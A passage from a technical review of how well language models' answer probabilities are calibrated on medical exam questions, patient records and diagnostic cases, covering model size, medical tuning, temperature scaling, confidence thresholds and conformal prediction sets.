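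The same report gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 86.1% on MedMCQA. At that accuracy, a model that always gave its chosen answer a probability of 100% would have an ECE of 13.9 points, lower than any uncorrected ECE in the MedMCQA tables above. A low uncorrected ECE in a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its probabilities distinguish its correct answers from its errors.

#### A check on medical images

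Byun and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence in the same runs, which makes the comparison more reliable. They asked eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters questions about medical images and estimated confidence from the agreement among 20 answers to each question. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56.2% at 2B to 65.1% at 32B. But its mean confidence rose by about as much, from 86.0% to 95.4%, and its ECE barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.307. InternVL3 was less accurate at 38B than at 8B and had a higher ECE, 0.231 compared with 0.204.

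Across the three model families and different question types, moving to a larger model reduced adaptive calibration error in eight comparisons and increased it in seven. Many of these questions were open-ended, so the results don't contradict those from MedMCQA, but they show that greater accuracy doesn't lower ECE when confidence rises with it.

### The claim that larger models are better calibrated

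The best-known evidence that larger models are better calibrated comes from pretrained models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, which includes the six medical subjects, and from several general collections, the largest of which was BIG-bench. The researchers labelled the options with letters in the prompt and read the probability of each letter. They computed ECE from the probability of the selected option, using ten equal-count bins.

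Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and the 52B model's calibration curve was close to the diagonal on most sets. Including five solved examples in the prompt also improved calibration. Unlike on MedMCQA, higher accuracy doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration across the BIG-bench tasks. A nearly calibrated model is less confident on harder tasks, so low accuracy alone doesn't produce a high ECE.

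When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the 52B model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help. Some medical exams include such options, so a good result on ordinary lettered questions may not apply to them.

Calibration also depended on the stage of training. Versions of the same models trained with human feedback appeared very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three question sets. Some later post-trained models need much stronger corrections. Mariya's fitted temperature for Qwen2.5-7B on English medical questions was 8.7.

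The claim therefore held for base models with up to 52 billion parameters that answered lettered questions directly. The *SupportCal* models show a similar trend before correction, but they are post-trained, and their trend probably has a different cause.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) reported a benefit of size for post-trained models too. They wrote 100 medical questions in which a familiar pattern suggests a wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but has no brain. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, while five physicians averaged 66%.

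Kim and colleagues estimated confidence from agreement across 15 runs and found that larger models were generally better calibrated but still overconfident. They judged calibration partly by Brier score, which also improves with accuracy, so their result can't separate better calibration from higher accuracy.

### Patient records in Finnish

Saukkoriipi and colleagues' main test used up to 21 questions about each of 183 real patients, such as which breast had the tumour and whether treatment began before surgery. A breast cancer specialist answered the questions. Each model received the patient's whole record, mostly in Finnish, with a question and its possible answers. The final set had 1,664 questions.

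To test calibration, Saukkoriipi and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and applied a softmax to the averages. They used ten equal-width bins. Mean confidence in the table below is their reported bias (mean confidence minus accuracy) plus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 0.839 | 0.238 | 0.397 |
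| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 0.964 | 0.045 | 0.277 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.9% | 0.732 | 0.156 | 0.539 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 0.744 | 0.193 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.617 | 0.186 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.834 | 0.123 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 0.988 | 0.039 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.2% | 0.971 | 0.059 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 0.885 | 0.083 | 0.478 |

In each family, the larger model was more accurate but not always better calibrated. ECE fell with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 and rose in MedGemma and Qwen3. The Qwen3 4B model was overconfident, while the 30B model was mostly underconfident. "Size" is ambiguous for the Qwen3 30B model, which uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token.

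Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy, but Llama 3.1's ECE is three times as high. Differences in training can therefore affect calibration more than a large difference in size. But Llama 3.3's low ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the model nearly always gave its answer a probability close to 100% and happened to be right 95% of the time.

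Several models are underconfident, which is unusual and may partly result from the scoring. If all the options have three tokens, averaging divides each option's summed log-probability by three, which has the same effect as a temperature of 3. A log-probability gap of 3 between two options then becomes a gap of 1, and the leading option's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73. These ECEs are therefore not comparable with those from answer letters. The scoring is unlikely to explain the difference between the two 70B Llama models, since both scored the same options.

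### Medical tuning

Developers often train a general model further on medical text and questions. The effect on calibration varies, even when the effect on accuracy is small.

In the Finnish results, Gemma 3 and MedGemma had almost the same accuracy at each size, but MedGemma was much less confident, with a mean confidence of about 0.74 at both sizes. At 4B, MedGemma had a lower ECE than Gemma 3, which was overconfident. At 27B, MedGemma had a higher ECE (0.193 versus 0.045) because Gemma 3's high confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

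MedGemma 27B's maximum calibration error (MCE) was 0.707, against 0.277 for Gemma 3 27B. MedGemma's ECE equals its mean underconfidence, so it must have been underconfident in practically every bin. Its worst bin therefore almost certainly held answers with a confidence below 0.3, more than 70% of which were right. A clinician relying on these probabilities would check many correct answers unnecessarily, which wastes time but is less dangerous than trusting wrong ones.

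MedGemma 4B had a lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B but a higher MCE. Its mean confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy. Its ECE of 0.156 therefore came from overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others, and a single temperature may not correct both.

Another medical model erred in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data. On 1,495 five-option questions about the meaning of medical terms, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The general model was clearly better at judging whether 2,990 terms in patient notes were jargon, with 58.8% against 53.1%. Reliability diagrams show that the medical model was more overconfident on both tasks.

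On the jargon task, the medical model was wrong and the general one right for 368 terms. The medical model called an ordinary term jargon in 367 of these cases. The average gap between its two logits was 3.04, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.95. When only the general model was wrong, the gap was 1.64, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.84. Temperature scaling would not change any of these wrong answers, but a correction with a separate constant for each answer could reverse some of them.

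Keng and Sun say they can't attribute the difference to medical training itself, because UltraMedical's data and training procedure may matter too. They tried to train a controlled version but couldn't make one that was good enough. MedGemma's confidence was lower and UltraMedical's was higher, which is another reason not to expect every medical model to err in the same direction.

The benefit of medical tuning to accuracy is also uncertain. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found MedGemma more accurate than Gemma 3 of the same size on every text question set it tested, including MedMCQA. But in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, a newer general model, Qwen3 VL 4B, scored 63.7% on MedMCQA, against 59.8% for MedGemma 1.5 4B. *Mind the Gap*, the comparison of clinical specialties, found that medical models tended to do better at around 8 billion parameters but not at larger sizes, where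 Llama 3.1 70B beat the medically tuned OpenBioLLM 70B. Some larger models in that study had a lower AUROC than smaller ones despite higher accuracy, because they were very confident in the few answers they got wrong. A hospital choosing between a general and a medical model would need to measure accuracy, calibration and discrimination for both on its own questions, and fit a separate correction to each.

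## Testing probabilities on new kinds of question and setting a threshold

A correction fitted on one exam can fail on another, because the same confidence may correspond to a different accuracy when the specialty, format or patients change. Most published subgroups are too small to reveal a modest failure. Anyone who wants to leave confident answers unchecked therefore has to choose and test a confidence threshold on questions like those the model will answer.

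### Why a correction can fail on new questions

A correction estimates how accurate a model's answers are at each level of raw confidence, and it works on new questions as long as that relation stays the same. It still works on harder questions if the model's confidence falls to match its lower accuracy. It fails when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, for example because the wrong options are more plausible.

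Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature for their model, MedJev, on MedQA training questions and tested it on three other question sets.

| Question set | ECE before | ECE with the MedQA temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option version of MedQA | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| Diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| DiagnosisArena, 915 difficult published cases | 0.071 | 0.112 |

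On DiagnosisArena, the temperature fitted on other questions raised expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half. ECE also rose slightly on MedQA's own five-option test questions, from about 0.04 to 0.05, so the change of question type doesn't fully explain the increase. MedJev was already close to calibrated, so a new temperature could improve its calibration only a little and could easily make it worse. MedBayes-Lite's errors also grew when its developers moved it from MedMCQA to MedQA.

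For a very overconfident model, a temperature fitted on other questions is still much better than none. Mariya's fitted temperature for Qwen was 8.7 on the English questions and 10.9 on the Arabic ones. If the Arabic temperature gives an answer a confidence of 0.45 and the other three options are equally probable, the English temperature would give that answer 0.51. This difference of 0.06 is small compared with Qwen's overconfidence of 0.486 on the Arabic questions before temperature scaling.

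Yes-or-no predictions have a further problem because the share of "yes" cases varies from place to place. MedJev's mean predicted risk of death in hospital was 0.312, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, but these all needed to move down. Platt scaling can lower them all, and with 50 labelled patients it cut the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03.

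### Telling a real difference from chance

The following check shows whether a correction works equally well for several groups of questions.

1. Define the groups before looking at the results.
2. Fit one correction on a mixture of questions and apply it to every group.
3. For each group, subtract accuracy from mean confidence.
4. Divide this difference by its standard error, roughly √[c(1 − c) / n] for n questions with a mean confidence of c.
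5. Raise the limit for a notable result to allow for the number of groups.
6. Repeat the test on new questions for any group that exceeds the limit.

Step 3 uses the overall difference because chance doesn't inflate it in small groups, as it does ECE.

With 145 questions and a mean confidence of 0.8, the standard error is 0.033. For a single group, a difference of more than 0.065 between mean confidence and accuracy would be significant at the usual 5% level. But with 11 such groups, a calibrated model has a 43% chance of exceeding that limit in at least one of them. A limit of about 0.094 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Reliably detecting that a model is five points more overconfident in one specialty than in another takes about 1,000 questions in each.

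When the same question can appear in two forms, such as in two languages or with and without a detail about the patient, comparing the two answers to each question makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a change in wording turns 40 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, out of 1,000. Accuracy falls by two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with two separate samples of 1,000 questions. McNemar's test, which is paired, counts only the 60 changed results, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

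### Specialties and question types

*Mind the Gap*, the comparison of clinical specialties, tests ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The six common specialties have 145 questions each, drawn from MedQA and MedMCQA. The five less common ones have between 106 and 372 each, from the MedExQA collection. The study also sorts all the questions into six types. The table gives accuracy for three models in some of these groups.

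| Group | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 75.0% | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Paediatrics | 84.8% | 88.6% | 77.9% |
| Clinical psychology | 92.5% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Speech-language pathology | 34.2% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Definitions (all specialties) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Procedures (all specialties) | 68.6% | 63.1% | 71.5% |

None of the ten models scored above 35% on the speech-language pathology questions, including models that scored above 85% elsewhere. Any correction fitted on the other specialties would therefore fail on this one. If a model's corrected confidence averaged 0.80 on these questions, it would be overconfident by at least 0.45. The low scores could reflect faults in the questions or the answer key rather than an unusually hard specialty, but the study doesn't establish which.

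The researchers estimated confidence from the agreement among ten sampled answers. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on harder types of question. Of the seven models compared, OpenBioLLM was the most accurate on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A model chosen for its accuracy in one area may therefore need the closest checking there.

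Some of the differences between specialties are less certain. Llama 3.1 70B was better calibrated than DeepSeek-R1-70B in paediatrics, but this finding is based on 145 questions, has a p-value of 0.05, and is one of many comparisons the data allow. The study also used raw confidence scores throughout, so it shows that reliability varies between groups but not how much of that variation would remain after the scores were corrected.

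### A sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026) then tested in *Calibrated?* whether a detail irrelevant to the answer changes a model's reliability. They took 2,364 MedQA questions about adult patients and added one sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. Nine models answered each version ten times, with the options in a new order each time. Confidence was 1 minus the normalized entropy of the ten answers, which is stricter than simple agreement. If nine of the ten answers agree, for example, confidence is 0.77 rather than 0.9.

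The table shows how a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation affected five of the models. Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and the last two columns are for the sentence saying that the patient identifies as homosexual.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change, "heterosexual" | Change, "homosexual" | Change in confidence | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
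| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | −1.7 | −2.6 | −3.4 | +5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6% |

The "heterosexual" sentence, which serves as a control, also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine models, so part of the drop comes from adding any irrelevant sentence. The "homosexual" sentence caused a statistically significant drop in seven models. The effects of the two sentences differed by 4.6 points for OpenBioLLM and by about half a point for GPT-5.1.

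Testoni and Calixto interpret the higher Brier scores as a sharp decline in calibration. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the Brier score also rises when accuracy falls towards 50%. OpenBioLLM's lower accuracy alone would raise the uncertainty part of its score by 0.034, about as much as the score's total increase. A more direct measure is the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy. By that measure, GPT-4.1-mini became about three points more overconfident and OpenBioLLM about two, while the other seven models changed by one point or less. A correction fitted on ordinary questions would still be roughly right on average for most of these models. The added sentence also changed their answers, which is a larger concern.

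Together, the descriptors "homosexual" and "Catholic" lowered Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 5.6 points, more than the sum of their separate drops of 2.4 and 1.1 points. But in six of the nine models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell on open-ended versions of the questions, by 3.8 points with the "homosexual" sentence and by 0.6 with the control. In one case, it had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, but with the added sentence it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported. Its confidence stayed high, so no confidence threshold would catch an error like this.

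### Models that return option probabilities directly

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls a "System One" model. A user supplies a case and a question with a fixed list of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe AI says it trained Jev to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. Within a month, independent leaderboards listed more than 100 such decision models. They include Clef from Cloudflare, Microsoft-Decision-1, and GPT-6 Luna when used through OpenAI's Decisions API.

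MedJev, which builds on an open imitation of Jev, uses the existing method of applying a softmax to the option letters, as in the thyroid example. Jev's own architecture is undisclosed.

#### Jev on four medical question sets

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested Jev 1.13 on three larger sets and 34 New England Journal cases. MetaMedQA contains exam questions with six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

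| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 1,373 | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| DiagnosisArena | 915 | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

These samples are large enough to show that the same threshold gives different error rates on different tasks. At a threshold of 0.90, Jev made about one error in 15 answers on exam questions and about one in four on difficult diagnoses. It was overconfident on average on every set, by 6 to 14 points. It answered 61.8% of the 34 journal cases correctly, but the researchers judged that sample too small to measure calibration.

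Tasks based on numbers are another weakness. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 15 medical datasets. Two versions of Jev scored 75% to 77% on judgements from clinical text but only 36% to 39% on assessments of vital signs and other measurements. On one set of fetal heart recordings, they did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. Jev's answers were stable when only the format changed. Reordering the options changed 6% to 7% of them, compared with 14% for OpenJev, the open imitation.

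#### Exam questions and diagnostic cases in rheumatology

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) compared two kinds of rheumatology task. The first was 172 questions from the Spanish specialty-training exam, in Spanish and in English translation. The table gives the Spanish result first. GPT-6 Sol is a generative model, used here with medium reasoning, that gives its probabilities in its reply.

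| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.0%, 91.9% | 0.030, 0.010 | 75.6%, 76.7% | 98.5%, 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7%, 97.7% | 0.049, 0.062 | 78.5%, 73.8% | 99.3%, 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4%, 99.4% | 0.016, 0.014 | 98.8%, 98.8% | 100%, 100% |

This comparison tests the effect of language much better than Mariya's two unrelated sets do, because the questions are the same in both languages. Language had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the interval for Jev runs from 5.2 points worse in English to 2.3 points better. The gap between Jev's two ECEs means little, since a change in three or four answers could produce it.

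The second task used diagnostic vignettes, mostly published reports of rare diseases, with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each. The main analysis covers the 52 cases whose correct diagnosis was among the candidates.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean probability minus accuracy | Answers at 0.90 or above | Of these, correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 50.0% | +0.159 | 13 | 11 (84.6%) | 58% to 96% |
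| GPT-6 Luna | 63.5% | +0.068 | 22 | 21 (95.5%) | 78% to 99% |
| Clef | 59.6% | +0.028 | 5 | 5 (100%) | 57% to 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | +0.327 | 15 | 11 (73.3%) | 48% to 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.9% | +0.044 | 23 | 23 (100%) | 86% to 100% |

Jev was almost perfectly calibrated on the exam questions, so a correction fitted to them would have changed almost nothing and left it overconfident on the vignettes. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident by five or six points on the exam, so a correction fitted there would have raised its probabilities on the vignettes, where they were already somewhat too high.

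Fifty-two cases are enough to support only some of these comparisons. Jev's overconfidence of 0.159 has a standard error of at most 0.066, so it is probably real, and Microsoft-Decision-1's overconfidence of 0.327 is certainly real. The differences for GPT-6 Luna, Clef and GPT-6 Sol could all be chance. Jev's accuracy on its most confident answers fell from 98.5% to 84.6%, but the lower figure is based on only 13 answers, two of which were wrong. If Jev's true error rate were the same on both tasks, a difference this large would still occur about 4% of the time. The larger DiagnosisArena result makes the drop more believable. We can't tell from these data which decision model is best on vignettes, because Madrid-García and colleagues didn't compare the models with one another.

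Many of the questions and case reports were already public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. That could make their accuracy and calibration look better than they would be on new patients.

### Choosing a threshold

A probability threshold separates the answers a clinician checks from those that go through unchecked. Setting it starts with how accurate the unchecked answers need to be.

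1. Choose a target accuracy, such as 95%.
2. Sort a set of labelled questions by confidence, and find the lowest threshold above which the answers meet the target.
3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to a separate test set.
4. Report the coverage (the share of questions answered) and the error rate among the retained answers, with an interval.
5. Repeat step 4 for each specialty, language or group of patients that matters.

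Qwen's seven bins on 1,408 English questions after temperature scaling show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Answers retained | Coverage | Error among retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,408 | 100% | 43.7% |
| 0.6 | 688 | 48.9% | 25.4% |
| 0.7 | 440 | 31.3% | 18.4% |
| 0.8 | 169 | 12.0% | 7.7% |

For a target accuracy of 90%, the threshold would be 0.8, and a clinician would still have to answer 88% of the questions. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 87% to 95%, so these 169 answers don't establish that accuracy reaches 90%. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds that met it by chance, so step 3 needs new questions.

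Confirming that a model meets a high accuracy target requires many retained answers. Showing with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95% takes 59 retained answers with no errors, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. GPT-6 Sol's 23 correct answers out of 23 in rheumatology are compatible with a true error rate above 10%.

How much a threshold helps depends on the model and the questions. Mariya ranked questions by the margin between the top two options and measured how the error rate changed as the models answered fewer of them.

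| Model and language | All questions | Most confident 60% | Most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.308 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.493 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.590 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.658 | 0.543 |

Jais was wrong on more than half of the Arabic questions it was most confident about, so no threshold in this range would make its answers safe to leave unchecked.

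#### What a temperature changes

Correcting confidence with a temperature changes the meaning of any fixed threshold. Most of Qwen's English answers had a raw confidence above 0.99, but none of the test answers reached 0.90 after correction, so a hospital that kept a threshold of 0.90 would go from accepting most answers to accepting none. At Qwen's temperature of 8.7, a raw confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.33 if the other three options are equally probable.

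Temperature scaling hardly changes the ranking of answers by probability, so a new threshold that keeps the same number of answers will keep nearly the same ones. Scaling therefore adds little accuracy at a given coverage (the share of questions answered), but it makes a threshold easier to set in advance.

Comparing two models at the same threshold can mislead, because one may reach it on many more questions than the other. On MetaMedQA, 93.4% of Jev's answers with a probability of 0.90 or higher were correct, against 85.9% of GPT-6 Sol's. But Jev gave a probability that high on only 52.9% of the questions, and GPT-6 Sol on 93.2%. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho raised GPT-6 Sol's threshold until it answered 52.8% of the questions, its accuracy was 94.2%. Jev was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146, but its probabilities were no better for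 choosing which answers to accept.

The question format also changes the probabilities. Du and colleagues asked models about each option separately ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and divided each probability of "yes" by the total over the options. In their illustration, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, so the first option gets 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. The ordinary format gives it 0.82, so a threshold of 0.90 would accept the answer only with separate questions. For Jev, the separate questions also gave more accurate retained answers at every matched level of coverage, so they improved the ranking of answers as well as changing the scale of the probabilities. Some other models didn't benefit.

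### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Split conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. The set contains the correct option with a probability chosen in advance. In this method, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the correct option, not the share of questions answered.

1. Set aside m labelled questions that played no part in fitting a temperature.
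2. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability of the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability.
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new question, include every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

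Suppose there are nine calibration questions with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.26, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, and the target is 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.85, and the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the thyroid question, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.16, 0.74 and 0.04, the set is B and C.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions. In eight of them, the score is no higher than q, so the correct option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

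Mariya applied the method to both models over 100 random splits, using a quarter of the questions to fit a temperature, a quarter to find q and half to test the result. Coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings, which included targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The next table describes the sets at the 90% target, after temperature scaling.

| Model and language | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
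|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would meet the same target if they included 90% of the options, so Jais's sets were barely better than random. Even Qwen's English sets averaged 2.5 of the four options. Lowering the target to 80% cut the average to 1.9, and raising it to 95% increased it to 3.0. Temperature scaling hardly changed the average size but reduced the number of one-option sets.

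#### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The 90% coverage is an average over all questions and over many possible calibration sets. With a single random split, coverage for Qwen on English questions could plausibly fall between 86% and 94%.

The 90% figure is an average over sets of all sizes and doesn't hold for each size separately. Qwen's one-option sets, the only ones that give a definite answer, were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Sets that contained every option were always right, which raised the average to 90%.

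The coverage guarantee also does not apply to each subject separately. In Mariya's results, Qwen's coverage ranged from 81% to 96% across English subjects and from 78% to 96% across Arabic ones. The lowest English figure, for microbiology, is based on 74 questions and could be due to chance, given the number of subjects. The lowest Arabic figure, for surgery, is based on 128 questions. It is more than four standard errors below the target and is probably a real shortfall. Calculating a separate q for each subject would address this, but would require labelled questions in every subject.

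If new questions come from a different source, the argument about ranks no longer holds. Coverage can also fall short for other reasons. *Mind the Gap* reports coverage of 85.5% for Llama 3.1 70B on 870 questions against a target of 90%, a shortfall too large to be due to chance. Its sets came from 20 sampled answers per question and averaged only 1.08 options. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the correct option was sometimes missing from the samples.

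Thresholds and conformal sets also assume that one of the listed options is right. MetaMedQA includes 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose a medical answer for 52 of them, "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. In the rheumatology study, the list of options for another 18 vignettes didn't include the correct diagnosis, and a threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted at least one wrong answer from six of the nine model setups. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" to the options for those 18 cases, GPT-6 Luna chose it four times and GPT-6 Sol never did.
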